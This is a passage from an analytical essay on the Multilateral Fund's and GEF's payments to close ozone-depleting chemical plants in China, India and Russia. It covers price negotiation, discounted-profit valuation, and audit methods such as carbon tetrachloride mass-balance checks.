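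It is more certain that they stopped around 1 August than that they stopped on that exact day. FactChecker's *Explained* says that CFCs were out of use in India by 2008, except for the pharmaceutical grade in inhalers. Mongabay India's *The journey of phasing out ozone depleting substances* (2025) cites a 2014 report in which the environment ministry claims to have ended the production and consumption of CFCs, CTC and halons. That is the government's own account, and the ministry's ozone cell, which was set up to manage the phase-out, had an interest in reporting success.

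### Letting China and India make gas for inhalers

Asthma inhalers were the last large use of CFCs that governments were reluctant to cut off. The treaty lets its parties authorise production for essential uses after the general deadline, but China and India had signed stricter agreements with the Fund. Even with an authorisation, either country could break its agreement and face a penalty if it exported CFCs to foreign inhaler makers.

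In late 2009 the parties asked the Executive Committee to consider changing both agreements, and it did so in April 2010. The new terms allowed China and India to produce pharmaceutical-grade CFCs for export during 2010, subject to a yearly review, as long as the gas met another country's essential needs. UNEP's 2010 report reproduces the conditions. Each exporting country had to collect:

- the inhaler maker's order, its invoices and the producer's export papers;
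- approvals from the governments of both the importing and the producing country;
- the quantity of raw materials that went into each production run;
- the quantities of pharmaceutical-grade gas and of lower-grade gas that came out;
- transport, storage and disposal records showing that the lower-grade gas had been destroyed;
- audit reports confirming all of this.

The lower-grade gas was the main risk. A production run for inhalers also yields some gas that is not pure enough to inhale but would work in a refrigerator, and a producer could sell it illegally. The producing country therefore had to keep this output as low as possible and pay to destroy it, and the World Bank had to confirm that the producer had access to a destruction method the parties had approved.

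The Fund's secretariat would also check a producer's export figures by asking the importing country how much gas had arrived. A producer that overstated its exports to hide domestic sales would have needed the foreign government to repeat the false figure. Auditors could use raw material records to compare the CTC a plant had used with the gas it had declared.

The penalty was weaker, in that the Committee "would consider" applying the penalty clause if the audit found excess production. India's scheduled payments under the 1999 agreement had ended by 2010, so it is not clear how much money the Committee could still have withheld.

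The agreements ended ordinary CFC production but did not remove all the capacity. In 2010 the Committee evidently believed that China or India, and probably both, could still make CFCs, since it would otherwise have had no reason to permit production.

### The smaller producers

Mexico, Venezuela and Argentina each dealt with the Fund over a single company (Quimobásicos in Mexico, Produven in Venezuela and FIASA in Argentina). All three companies also made HCFC-22, so the problem of swing plants arose in Latin America as well.

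With only one producer, a government can't hold a tender or let firms trade quotas, so the price has to come from negotiation and whatever auditors can learn from the company's accounts. But monitoring is easier, because if national output exceeds the limit, only one factory can be responsible. No domestic rival can expand to take over its customers, though imports still could.

The Fund also reached closure deals with Romania and North Korea. Romania, once a recipient of the Fund's money, sat on its Executive Committee in 2008 as one of the seven members for industrialised countries, according to UNEP's report for that year.

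In July 2010 the Committee postponed several projects in North Korea because it could not communicate properly with the country's ozone office and kept having trouble getting money into the country. The projects came from UNEP and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and were separate from the closure deal. But a contract that pays in instalments against verified results also needs a working payment channel and responsive officials.

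### Why Russia needed a separate fund

In 1992 Russia made 74,000 ODP tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, about a tenth of the world total. It missed the industrialised countries' deadlines of 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs. According to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009), the parties expressed concern and urged Russia to act in six decisions between 1995 and 2002.

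In 1995 the GEF opened an ozone programme for Russia and other former communist countries that could not use the Multilateral Fund. According to the World Bank, a country could use the GEF programme only after it had ratified the 1990 London amendment and the parties had endorsed its national programme.

Most of the GEF's ozone money in Russia, US$48.1 million, went to firms that used these chemicals, such as aerosol makers. The World Bank organised a separate "special initiative" for the producers. In October 1998 ten donor governments met in Moscow and pledged US$19 million towards closing Russia's CFC and halon plants by 2000. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* says the GEF made a further US$10 million available, while the GEF Evaluation Office puts the GEF's contribution at US$8.5 million.

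Producers in other industrialised countries had closed their plants without such help, so Russia was being paid after breaking rules that they had kept. Donors paid because Russian factories could have supplied the closed plants' former customers. In 1998 Russia had half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, according to World Bank figures in edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

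### Paying only after the plants had closed

edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* reports that most of the money went to seven enterprises. The rest paid for Russian and foreign experts to monitor the closures and for help to the government agencies that would enforce them. The government banned production from 20 December 2000. The enterprises received their money only after inspectors confirmed that the plants had shut, and the World Bank was to keep monitoring the sites for five years.

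Because the donors paid only after closure, they could not lose their money to a plant that stayed open. The companies, however, had to stop earning before they received anything and trust foreign governments to pay. India's firms took much less of that risk because their first instalment came ten years before the final deadline.

The three largest deals compare as follows:

| | China (CFCs) | India | Russia |
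|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | US$150 million | US$82 million, plus US$3.17 million for stopping early | US$27.5–29 million |
| Quantity | About 50,000 tonnes a year | 22,588 tonnes a year | Potential output of about 140,000 tonnes a year, including halons |
| Recipients | Plants that won tenders or sold quotas | Four firms | Seven enterprises |
| Payment | Yearly instalments | Instalments from 1999 to 2009 | After closure |
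| End of ordinary production | July 2007 | August 2008, as agreed | December 2000 |

Closing Russia's capacity cost less per kilogram than closing India's, but how much less depends on the tonnage used. The GEF puts the cost at 20 cents per kilogram of ODP, which is the lower total divided by 140,000 tonnes. That tonnage is what the factories could have made, and much of this capacity was probably idle after the Soviet economy collapsed. The GEF Evaluation Office credits the initiative with closing nearly 29,000 ODP tonnes of production capacity. Dividing the same money by that quantity gives about 95 cents, which is much closer to India's US$3.63 but still well below it. Russia's producers were also in a weak position to bargain, since the law already required them to close.

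Idle capacity is difficult to price because paying to close a plant prevents emissions only if the plant would otherwise have restarted as the economy recovered. The GEF aimed to stop these countries from returning to their old practices once growth resumed. Ukraine asked for money to stop making methyl bromide, another ozone-depleting substance, but the World Bank did not approve the request. The site has been unused since 2002 and has fallen into disrepair, and the evaluators thought it unlikely ever to run again. One disused plant proves little about Russia's much larger industry, but it shows that some capacity disappears without payment.

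Elsewhere in the Russian programme, the evaluators were more critical of grants based on capacity. The GEF calculated its support for two aerosol makers from a capacity of 20 million cans a year, although they had made only 4.3 million and 6 million in 1996.

One chemical producer told the evaluators that its payment for ending 6,124 tonnes of CFC production was appropriate, but that its operating costs had since risen because the closure upset the balance between the chemicals made on the site. Chemical plants often rely on one production line to use up what another produces, so a payment based only on lost CFC sales can miss part of the cost.

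### How late the Russian closure came

Russia promised in 1998 to end CFC and halon production by 1 June 2000. It missed that date by about six months, and the ban on CFCs came almost five years after the treaty's original deadline. In a decision published by UNEP, the parties recorded that Russia had missed its targets for 1999 and 2000 but welcomed the closure.

Some producers used the delay to build up stocks. The GEF Evaluation Office found that Russia made and stockpiled these chemicals after the project had begun, which raised its recorded consumption above the starting level because the treaty counts domestic stockpiles as consumption. An announced closing date gives producers a reason to stockpile, because the stock becomes more valuable once production stops. A payment that depends only on closing the plant by that date does nothing to discourage stockpiling. India's yearly ceilings,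 however, limited how much a firm could make in advance.

The evaluation gives conflicting accounts of when Russia stopped making CTC. According to one passage, it stopped before the GEF's project began in 1998, but according to another, production for uses without an exemption continued past the deadline and appears to have ended only in 2003.

Even with these delays, Russia closed its plants about two years after the donors' pledge, while India had ten years. The evaluators compared four countries supported by the GEF with four supported by the Multilateral Fund. From the start of funding, the GEF countries took an average of 4.5 years to end consumption, and the Fund countries took 17.3. The evaluators' conclusion that the developing countries could have moved as fast is probably too strong, because the Fund countries had a legal right to more time, and economic collapse in the former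 communist countries had removed most of the demand before the money arrived.

### What lasted in Russia, and what didn't

The evaluators visited two of the former production sites and did not mention any restart in their summary. Russia continued to make or use small quantities of CFCs for medical aerosols and aerospace, under exemptions that the parties renewed each year. The evaluators judged that closing most of the Russian plants had reduced illegal trade worldwide at the time.

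By 2009, however, Russian firms said that CFCs were easy to buy locally. Labels suggested that they might have come from China. Interceptions had become frequent in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, where most of the illegal trade also reportedly originated in China. Closing the Russian factories had therefore stopped Russian supply, but demand remained and foreign suppliers met part of it. Old refrigerators still needed refilling, and repairing one with a CFC compressor cost about half as much as buying a new one. Most customs officers had no training in these chemicals and no equipment to detect them.

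Demand for halon also remained. National experts estimated that Russian fire-fighting systems still contained 5,000 to 11,000 tonnes of halon. The GEF had planned to help recover and store it for reuse, but the equipment the programme proposed to buy did not meet the World Bank's procurement rules, so that part of the programme never happened.

The closures outlasted the offices that ran the phase-out. Russia abolished the project's management unit in 2004, and the World Bank's five years of monitoring were due to end a year or two later. By 2009 the evaluators could find no ministry staff actively managing policy on these chemicals, and the government no longer collected data on the chemicals systematically. About US$3 million of the special initiative's money remained in its account, and World Bank staff told the evaluators that Russia could have it if the ministry submitted well-planned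 proposals.

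## How was the price of closure set?

In principle, the Multilateral Fund paid owners what closing would cost them. Most of that cost was lost future profit, which nobody could measure directly, so the two sides negotiated the amount. India first asked for US$250 million and accepted US$82 million. China also negotiated its total of US$150 million for its CFC plants, and tenders only determined how the Chinese government divided it.

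### What an owner could claim

The Fund's list of eligible costs includes the early retirement of productive capacity but gives no method for valuing it. The largest item in any claim was the profit the plant would have made until the law stopped production. This profit should be measured as the cash the owner loses by closing. Suppose a kilogram of CFC-12 sells for US$2.00 and takes US$1.40 of raw materials, power and wages to make. The owner loses 60 cents on every kilogram the plant no longer produces. An accountant might also subtract 20 cents for depreciation, the yearly share of what the plant cost to build, and report a profit of 40 cents. But the owner spent that money long ago and does not get it back by closing, so the loss is still 60 cents. A payment based on the accountant's figure would be a third too low.

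Paying an owner for the plant itself as well as for lost earnings would mostly count the same loss twice, because a CFC plant is worth what it can earn. Whatever the owner can sell as scrap or reuse elsewhere should reduce the payment.

An owner in a developing country would have had to pay for dismantling in 2010 anyway, so closing in 2000 only brought the cost forward. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, US$1 million due in ten years is worth about US$386,000 today, so paying it now leaves the owner about US$614,000 worse off. The same reasoning applies to severance pay for workers who would have stayed until 2010. For those who would have retired or left before then, all of the severance pay is an extra cost.

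### What ten more years of production were worth

Money due later is worth less than money today, so a valuer discounts each year's profit before adding them up. At 10 per cent:

present value = profit in year 1 ÷ 1.10 + profit in year 2 ÷ 1.10² + … + profit in year 10 ÷ 1.10¹⁰

A plant making 5,000 tonnes a year at a margin of 60 cents a kilogram would earn US$3.0 million a year. Ten years at full output would be worth US$18.4 million today. But from 2000 the treaty let a developing country produce at its baseline for five years, at half of it for two, and at 15 per cent of it for three. If the plant's share of the national limit stays the same, the first five years are worth US$11.4 million, the next two US$1.6 million and the last three US$0.6 million. The total is US$13.6 million, so the treaty's timetable alone cuts the price by about a quarter.

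The example's least safe assumption is that the margin stays at 60 cents. Scarcity may raise the margin as the limits fall, but India depended on foreign customers whose governments also had to cut consumption. According to Down To Earth's *Ozone protection* (1999), India made 24,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1997 and used only 7,000 tonnes at home. Any forecast of Indian profits therefore depended partly on how quickly other countries were expected to stop buying.

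### What the donors could dispute

Changing one assumption at a time shows how far the price moves:

| Assumption | Price (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| Treaty limits, 10% discount rate, 60-cent margin | 13.6 |
| 5% discount rate | 16.0 |
| 15% discount rate | 11.7 |
| Plant wears out after five years | 11.4 |
| 40-cent margin | 9.0 |
| Two fifths of capacity built after the cut-off date | 8.1 |
| Payment for 8,000 tonnes of capacity instead of 5,000 tonnes of output | 21.7 |

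A high discount rate favours the donors because it reduces the present value of future profits, especially the most distant ones. If prices rise by 5 per cent a year and the margin rises with them, a 10 per cent rate has nearly the same effect as a 5 per cent rate on a constant margin. The price is then about US$16 million, and an owner whose valuer ignores inflation receives US$2.5 million less.

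The treaty's production limits make a plant's remaining life matter less to its value. A plant that was going to wear out three years early would lose a fifth of its ten-year value without the treaty, but only 4 per cent under the limits, because it could have produced so little in those years. Donors would therefore gain little by arguing that a plant would not quite last until 2010, though they would gain much by arguing that it was about to fail.

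Idle capacity matters much more. In the example, an owner whose plant could make 8,000 tonnes but sells 5,000 would receive an extra US$8 million if the payment were based on capacity. The Russian closures raised the same problem.

The cut-off date is meant to stop owners from building plants in order to be paid for closing them. The Fund's older criteria generally gave no support to factories set up after 1995. Even that date was generous, because it allowed support for plants built after governments signed the treaty in 1987. In 2007, when the parties brought forward the end of HCFCs, they told the Executive Committee to change the criteria for factories built after 1995. As a result, according to UNEP's 2010 report, foam makers that used a certain imported HCFC mixture could qualify if they had started before 21 September 2007.

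There was a reasonable case for the later date, because developing countries could lawfully build HCFC factories throughout those years and the Fund itself had often paid firms to switch from CFCs to HCFCs. But a cut-off discourages building only if owners expect it to hold, and this one moved by 12 years. According to UNEP, the Committee was still negotiating the HCFC cut-off in 2009, two years after the parties had announced the faster timetable.

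The Fund exists to help developing countries, but part of any payment to a subsidiary of a European or American company would go to shareholders there. In 1999 the Committee decided that a firm could not reapply for a cancelled project if the project had been cancelled because ownership passed to an industrialised country (UNEP, *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties*, 1999). For a plant with mixed ownership, the obvious solution is to pay only for the local share. If a foreign company owned 40 per cent of the plant in the example, the price would fall to US$8.1 million.

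An owner and a donor could arrive at very different prices without either making absurd assumptions about the margin and the discount rate. An owner who assumes a margin of 80 cents and a discount rate of 5 per cent arrives at US$21.4 million, almost three times the US$7.8 million that a donor reaches by assuming 40 cents and 15 per cent.

### Which profits did the treaty take away?

The example assumes that, without a payment, the owner would have produced up to the treaty's limits and stopped in 2010. An owner could object that the treaty itself caused the loss, and that the Fund exists to cover the cost of complying with it. On that view, the loss should be measured against a world with no treaty. If the plant could have run at full output for another 20 years, closing it at once would cost the owner profits worth US$25.5 million instead of US$13.6 million.

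The choice matters even more for a plant that closes gradually. If the plant follows the treaty's timetable exactly and stops in 2010, it gives up no lawful profit, so on the first view the Fund owes its owner nothing. On the second view the Fund owes about US$12 million, the difference between what the plant earned under the treaty and what it could have earned without it.

Article 10 supports the second view because it covers the incremental costs of complying with the treaty, which a firm bears even if it closes no earlier than required. The donors had good reasons to prefer the first view. They were mostly paying for reductions beyond what the treaty required, and their own chemical companies had lost future profits without compensation. The Committee did not specify in its approval of India's agreement which comparison it used.

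### Where the figures came from

The firms held the accounts, so someone else had to check them. In India the World Bank did much of this work. A four-member team first collected data on the industry. Sagar (1998) reported in *World Bank Team On Cfc Phaseout* that nine people then arrived on 7 December 1998 to visit the plants of all four main producers in six days and appraise what the firms would need to switch to less harmful technology. The cost of switching can be much larger than the profits lost by closing, because a new factory for substitutes may cost more than an old CFC plant is worth. This may explain some of the gap between India's early figures and the final one.

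According to Sagar (1998), in *Cfc Producers To Get Multilateral Funds For Phaseout*, producers resented that the government expected them to end CFC production and find substitutes while the Fund's money went only to CFC users. They said their position was made worse because their plants could make only one product. This was not true of India's swing plants, which could make other products, so their owners had a weaker claim to compensation.

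India's halon plants went through a more formal process. The Indian government asked for a technical audit, and the Fund's secretariat hired a consulting firm to carry it out. The Committee did not let the World Bank start preparing the project until the audit was finished in 1999, although the Bank already had the money to do so. Such an audit separates the question of how much a plant can produce from the question of how much its owner should be paid, and the auditors worked for the Fund, which would pay the compensation, rather than for the firms. By 2010 the Committee had written standard terms of reference for auditing HCFC plants, making audits routine.

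Like India, the Bank probably stood to gain from a larger settlement, though its gain would have been small compared with the sums in dispute. The Committee approved US$12.96 million for India's first year, which is exactly the first instalment of US$12 million plus 8 per cent. The extra 8 per cent was probably the Bank's fee, which would have risen with the size of the settlement.

### How India's price fell to US$82 million

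The table combines two accounts by Down To Earth, from September 1999 and January 2000. The last column gives the margin that would justify each sum if the firms closed at once, received all the money immediately, and would otherwise have produced up to the treaty's limits. The calculation uses a discount rate of 10 per cent and India's 1999 output of 22,588 tonnes.

| Figure | US$ million | US$ per kg of yearly output | Margin needed (US$ per kg) |
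|---|---|---|---|
| Indian industry's estimate | 450 | 19.92 | 4.41 |
| India's first request | 250 | 11.07 | 2.45 |
| World Bank's estimate | 179 | 7.92 | 1.75 |
| India's reduced request | 101 | 4.47 | 0.99 |
| Settlement | 82 | 3.63 | 0.80 |
| Donors' last offer | 59 | 2.61 | 0.58 |
| Donors' earlier offer | 40 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

The industry's figure of US$450 million implies a profit of over four dollars per kilogram, which is hard to believe for a bulk chemical. Either the firms were including the cost of new factories or they were starting with a high figure to negotiate from. Even the Bank's estimate, which was three times the donors' last offer, implies a profit of US$1.75 per kilogram.

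The two accounts disagree about who proposed US$250 million. The September article attributes it to a World Bank team that reported in February 1999, while the January article says India asked for it and the Bank estimated US$179 million. The January version is more likely to be right, because Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported before the Committee's July meeting that Indian producers had demanded US$250 million and that the Bank had already cut the figure drastically.

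The settlement was US$2 million above the midpoint between India's reduced request and the donors' last offer. This suggests that neither side persuaded the other of its calculation, and that they roughly split the difference after each had moved to a number it could defend. Compared with the opening figures, the settlement was much closer to the donors' position, since India came down by US$168 million and the donors went up by US$42 million.

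Reports also disagree about when this happened. A Business Standard (1999) item filed under 5 June 1999 says that the two sides had settled on US$82 million. That date is almost certainly wrong. Business Standard's *Montreal meet on CFC begins tomorrow* (1999), dated 12 July, says that the Committee had yet to agree on the amount. The newspaper's archive also has a copy of that story under a May date, so its dates for that summer are unreliable. Down To Earth was still describing a wide gap in mid-September, and its later article places the final bargaining in Beijing, at the Committee's meeting of 24 to 26 November. But UNEP records that the "consensus agreement" the Committee approved there was dated 1 October. Most likely, negotiators reached the terms by 1 October and the full Committee confirmed them in Beijing.

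### Comparing China's price with India's

India received US$3.63 for each kilogram of yearly output, 22 per cent more than China's US$2.98. At China's rate, India would have received US$67 million.

The two prices are not strictly comparable, because China's is based on its 1997 output and India's on its 1999 output. Using China's 1998 output of 55,000 tonnes instead lowers its price to US$2.73. Some of China's many plants were also probably old and barely profitable. The agreements also differed in scope. China was paid to close its CFC capacity, while India, according to UNEP, was paid to close its CFC production "and eventually HCFC production capacity". Lok Sabha's *Funds for Ozone Depleting Substances* (2000), a later answer by the Indian government in the lower house of parliament, mentions only CFCs. If the Committee's wording governs, some of India's extra 65 cents paid for a promise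 about HCFCs, and when India's swing plants came up again, donors could argue that they had already paid.

India's payments were also worth less because they were spread over instalments until 2009. The total of US$82 million was worth about US$57.5 million at the end of 1999, at a discount rate of 10 per cent and assuming that the US$22 million due over the first two years was split equally between them. That is US$2.55 a kilogram, less than the donors' last offer would have been worth if they had paid it at once.

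These prices cannot be compared directly with the market price of a kilogram of the gas, because the Fund paid to end the production of a kilogram every year. Over the ten years from 2000, the treaty would have let a plant make the equivalent of 6.45 years of full output. If India had closed at once, US$3.63 would have prevented the production of 6.45 kilograms, at 56 cents per kilogram. That is a little over a quarter of an assumed selling price of US$2.

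But India closed gradually, which changes the result considerably. If its ceilings fell in a straight line from 22,588 tonnes in 1999 to zero in 2010, and its treaty baseline was close to its 1999 output, the agreement kept India about 36,000 tonnes in total below what the treaty already allowed. The Fund's US$82 million would then come to about US$2.26 for each kilogram prevented, roughly the price a customer would have paid for it. On the same assumptions, China's figure is about US$1.86.

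Closing producers still looked cheap by the Fund's own standards. In 1999 the Committee approved US$60.2 million for foam projects that would end 8,063 ODP tonnes of yearly use, or about US$7.50 a kilogram. Refrigeration projects cost about US$12 a kilogram. The comparison slightly understates the cost of ending production, because the Fund was also paying to convert users in the same countries. A kilogram of Indian CFC used in Indian foam could cost the Fund US$3.63 at the factory that made it and US$7.50 at the factory that used it.

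### What gave each side its bargaining power

India could refuse a deal and keep producing lawfully until 2010. Refusing would have cost the owners only the amount by which the Fund's offer exceeded their real losses, since they would have kept earning profits. In the worked example, the plant's remaining profits fall from US$13.6 million with ten years left to US$3.5 million with five years left, but the owner collects US$3.0 million a year in the meantime. Delay mainly hurt the donors, who wanted early reductions.

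The donors could also wait, up to a point. By the time India's negotiations ended, the CFC freeze was in force, so India could not lawfully answer a low offer by expanding. China had been in a stronger position in 1997, when the Fund faced fast growth with no limit on it. If India complied with the treaty, its production would end in 2010 even if the producers were paid nothing.

That "if" gave both sides some bargaining power. Down To Earth wrote in September 1999 that many developing countries had not yet met the July freeze. A government that has taken no money for its producers has less reason to enforce the later cuts against them. But India could not threaten to break the treaty to defend four companies without risking support for other projects, such as the conversion of Indian users, for which the Fund had approved US$47 million over three years.

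The donors' budget was the most visible constraint. According to UNEP, they pledged US$472.6 million to the Fund for 1997–99 and US$440 million for 2000–02. The agreements with China and India came to US$232 million, over half of the 2000–02 pledge. On 24 November 1999, the day the Beijing meeting opened, donors still owed US$124.3 million from earlier years and had paid only US$65.0 million of the US$157.9 million due for 1999. The Fund had US$19.6 million available. It could not have paid India's price in one sum, and the Committee's promise of "high priority" for the agreement suggests that later instalments would have to compete with other projects. The shortage of money made the donors' low offers more credible, while spreading the payments over ten years let them agree to a larger total.

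To reduce their costs, industrialised countries were pressing in late 1998 for loans to CFC producers instead of grants. India and other developing countries refused, because even an interest-free loan would add to their debts. At a 10 per cent discount rate, an interest-free loan of US$82 million, repaid in full after ten years, is worth about as much to the recipient as a grant of US$50 million. The United States presented a paper on such loans in March 1999, and by July the Committee was discussing principles from Canada, including that recipient governments should not have to take on additional official debt. India's agreement provided compensation instead of a loan.

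India and China, the two largest claimants, also belonged to the subgroup that negotiated their claims. The subgroup, whose other members were Brazil, Canada, Italy and the United States, drafted both production agreements. Business Standard names Vinod Vaish and Atul Bagai as the officials who were to argue India's case in July 1999. UNEP lists both as vice-chairmen of the Executive Committee that year, with Bagai in the post at the Beijing meeting that approved the money. Donors could still block any price they disliked, but India's place on the Committee probably made it harder for them to stick to an offer that India described as unfair.

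Each price also influenced the next. China's agreement, which the Committee approved in March 1999, became a reference point for both India and the donors. The donors' last offer to India was below China's rate, and India's reduced request was well above it. Donors also had to expect claims from smaller producers, and later from owners of HCFC plants, who could see the same totals. This concern proved justified in 2008, when the Committee began to prepare for the phase-out of HCFC production and set up a group to examine the practices of the earlier production agreements.

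### Were the firms overpaid?

Indian industry thought the Fund's payments were far too small. In a 1997 study, the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association, called the Fund's support for developing countries very low. Two years later, the producers' own estimate was more than five times what they received. The analysts who thought India had done well were comparing its price with China's, which was lower.

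Both arguments are weak. The industry's estimate came from the firms that stood to gain, and the comparison with China only shows that India got a better deal than China, which could mean China was underpaid.

A better test is to find the profit margin at which India's payments would equal its firms' losses. The instalments had a 1999 value of US$57.5 million, and the ceilings are again assumed to have fallen in a straight line. If the firms lost only the profit they could lawfully have earned under the treaty, the margin would have to be about US$2.34 per kilogram. That is more than the whole selling price in the example, so on this view the firms were very probably overpaid. If the loss also includes profits that the treaty took away, and the plants would have lasted another 20 years, a margin of about 50 cents per kilogram is enough. That is plausible for a working CFC plant, so on this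 view the price was roughly fair.

The share set aside for technical assistance would change either result only if it took up most of the money, but the firms' real margins could change both. UNEP and Down To Earth published the totals without the underlying accounts, so outsiders could not check whether the firms were earning 50 cents or a dollar.

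## How did the payers check that production had stopped?

Independent auditors compared each country's reported output with factory records, and the Multilateral Fund could hold back the next payment if the figures were too high. Purchases of carbon tetrachloride (CTC) were among the best evidence, because every tonne of CFC-11 or CFC-12 needs a minimum amount of it. These checks worked much better for factories the government already knew about than for those missing from its list. This weakness mattered after 2018, when investigators found illegal CFC-11 production in China.

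### One year of checks

During 2002, factory owners in China reported their output, and local environmental bureaus inspected the factories and sent in their own figures. According to Zhao and Ortolano, the environment agency compared the bureaus' figures with those from the industrial ministries, so it could notice a discrepancy before any outside auditor arrived.

The auditor visits after the year has ended and compares several sets of records at each plant. The operators' log gives the output of each production run, the invoices give sales, and the storage tanks hold whatever is left. These should balance:

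opening stock + output = sales + closing stock + losses

If a plant began the year with 400 tonnes of CFC-12 in its tanks and ended with 600, and its owner declared an output of 5,000 tonnes, its sales and losses should total 4,800 tonnes. If the invoices show sales of 5,100 tonnes, the plant made at least 300 tonnes more than its owner declared. The calculation has to include stocks because otherwise an owner could make gas in one year and pass it off as another year's output. Stocks still complicate the treaty's accounts, and UNEP lists five cases in 2024, reported by four countries, in which production or consumption exceeded the limit because of stockpiling.

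An owner who sells gas without an invoice can still make the records balance, so the auditor also checks purchases of raw materials.

The World Bank then reports to the Executive Committee. Under China's 1997 contract, the audit of 2002 production affected only the last fifth of the money for 2003. If an owner hid excess production in January 2002, China might therefore lose no money until well into 2003.

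India's agreement combined similar checks. The World Bank's index terms for its 2001 notice of the project include annual quotas, an independent audit, visits by Bank supervisors, corrective measures and delays in disbursement.

Under later agreements, the whole payment came after verification. An agreement published by UNIDO on HCFCs, the weaker ozone-depleting substances that replaced CFCs in many uses, requires a country to meet the conditions for a tranche at least eight weeks before the Committee's meeting. The country must also accept independent verification of its yearly limits and converted factories. The Committee met three times a year at the time, so a late audit could probably delay a payment by several months.

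### Who were the auditors?

China's 1997 contract required an independent audit, but in its 2014 account of the project, the World Bank did not name the auditors or explain who hired them. For India's halon plants, the Fund's secretariat hired the consultants itself.

The Fund later gave the job of commissioning audits to the agencies. Under rules that the Committee approved in 2010 for HCFC users, the agency in charge of a country's plan budgets for the verification and submits the report with the next funding request. UNEP reports that the Committee approved US$2.51 billion between 1991 and mid-2010, including US$251 million for the agencies' support costs, so an agency that commissions an audit of its own project has a financial interest in continuing that project. The agency also has a reputation to protect, and the donors on the Committee can question its report. Even so, having the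 secretariat hire the auditors would remove the conflict of interest at little cost.

Auditing also requires a chemical engineer, because an accountant can find a missing invoice but can't judge whether a plant could really have lost a tenth of its raw material.

### The raw-material check

Plants make CFC-11 and CFC-12 by replacing chlorine atoms in CTC with fluorine from hydrogen fluoride:

CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F (CFC-11) + HCl

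CCl₄ + 2HF → CCl₂F₂ (CFC-12) + 2HCl

Each molecule of CTC can yield only one molecule of CFC. A molecule of CTC has a relative mass of 153.8, against 137.4 for CFC-11 and 120.9 for CFC-12. Dividing the first figure by each of the others gives the smallest amount of CTC that a tonne of CFC can require. The same method works for hydrogen fluoride and for HCFC-22:

| Product | Main raw material | Minimum per tonne of product | Hydrogen fluoride per tonne |
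|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | CTC | 1.12 tonnes | 0.15 tonnes |
| CFC-12 | CTC | 1.27 tonnes | 0.33 tonnes |
| HCFC-22 | Chloroform | 1.38 tonnes | 0.46 tonnes |

Suppose an owner declares 5,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and the records show that the plant used 7,000 tonnes of CTC. The declared output needed at least 6,360 tonnes of CTC. The other 640 tonnes could have made about 500 more tonnes of CFC-12, so the plant may have produced up to 5,500 tonnes.

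Every plant loses some raw material through leaks, unwanted by-products and cleaning, so the auditor can't simply add 500 tonnes to the plant's output. If this plant normally turns 95 per cent of its CTC into CFC-12, then 5,000 tonnes should have taken about 6,700 tonnes of CTC. The remaining 300 tonnes could have made about 230 tonnes of unreported CFC-12. If the owner can show that the plant lost 9 per cent of its CTC that year, those losses account for the 300 tonnes.

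The argument is therefore mostly about losses, and the best way to judge them is by the plant's past use. If it used 1.34 tonnes of CTC per tonne of CFC-12 for three years and then 1.40 in the year its quota fell, the owner has to explain the change. An owner who exaggerated losses from the beginning would be harder to catch, because the false figure would look normal, but the auditor could compare the plant with others of the same design.

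The check works better against an owner who overstates output. An owner might do this to get a larger quota, or more compensation if it depends on past production. Suppose a plant used 6,700 tonnes of CTC in the base year, made 5,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and declared 5,500. Even with no losses, 6,700 tonnes of CTC could have made at most about 5,270 tonnes of CFC-12, so the auditor can prove the declaration false without knowing the plant's losses.

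Once the limits applied, most of the same owners had an incentive to under-report production instead. If a plant makes 5,000 tonnes every year but its owner declares 5,500 in the base year and 4,700 later, the reported cut of 800 tonnes never happened. Checking the CTC records for the base year as carefully as those for later years would expose much of this misreporting.

An owner could also lie about which CFC the plant made. Suppose the owner declares 2,500 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-12, which together need 5,980 tonnes of CTC. If the plant made only CFC-11, the same CTC would yield 5,340 tonnes, 340 more than declared, and the CTC records would still balance. Hydrogen fluoride use would reveal the difference, because the declared mixture needs about 1,190 tonnes of it and the real output needs only 780.

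The usual process for making a tonne of halon 1211 uses HCFC-22 and nearly a tonne of bromine. About half of the bromine comes out as hydrogen bromide, so a plant that recovers the bromine can buy much less. Bromine is still more useful to an auditor than HCFC-22, because a chemical company could claim to have sold its HCFC-22 as a refrigerant.

### Following CTC outside the plant

All these calculations depend on complete purchase records. An owner who secretly buys CTC and sells the CFCs can leave both out of the accounts. The auditor then has to look for other signs, such as electricity use or a reactor that ran for more days than the log shows.

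The next step is to check CTC across the whole country. Officials can add up what every CTC producer made, subtract exports, changes in stocks and all known lawful uses, and ask where the rest went. China made 61,332 ODP tonnes of CTC in 2001, which weighed about 55,800 tonnes because CTC has an ODP of 1.1. That would have been enough to make at most 49,800 tonnes of CFC-11. A large gap in the national figures would point to hidden CFC production even if officials did not know where the factory was.

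A small gap would not prove much, because a 5 per cent error in the 2001 total is about 2,800 tonnes of CTC, enough to make 2,500 tonnes of CFC-11. Supplies of CTC also continue after CFC plants close, because some chemical companies produce it as a by-product of making methylene chloride, a common solvent.

IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* describes newer Chinese rules for monitoring CTC. Methylene chloride producers with CTC as a by-product, and plants designed to use more than 1,500 tonnes of CTC a year as feedstock, must install automatic monitoring equipment and connect it to the environmental authorities' network. These rules clearly improve on yearly visits because owners have less time to alter the records. But a feedstock user just below the threshold, which does not have to install the equipment, could still divert enough CTC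 to make up to 1,340 tonnes of CFC-11.

The treaty's exemption for feedstock also makes checking harder, because inspectors looking for illegal CFC production now have to track a very large lawful trade in the same chemicals. Countries reported making almost 596,000 tonnes of phased-out substances in 2024, including CFCs and CTC, according to UNEP, presumably mostly for permitted uses.

### China's figures before 1997

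The production plans started from data that China's environment agency had no way to verify. The data came from industrial ministries, which had a reason to overstate consumption. Some ministries also knew little about their own industries, and market reforms had reduced the ministries' access to enterprises.

Overstated figures for 1995 and 1996 would also have raised the treaty's baseline and made later reductions look larger. Suppose that true consumption was 100 in each of the three baseline years and that the ministries reported 110 in the first two. The baseline would then be 106.7. A country that reported 53.3 in 2005 would appear to have made the required 50 per cent cut, but the true cut would be 46.7 per cent.

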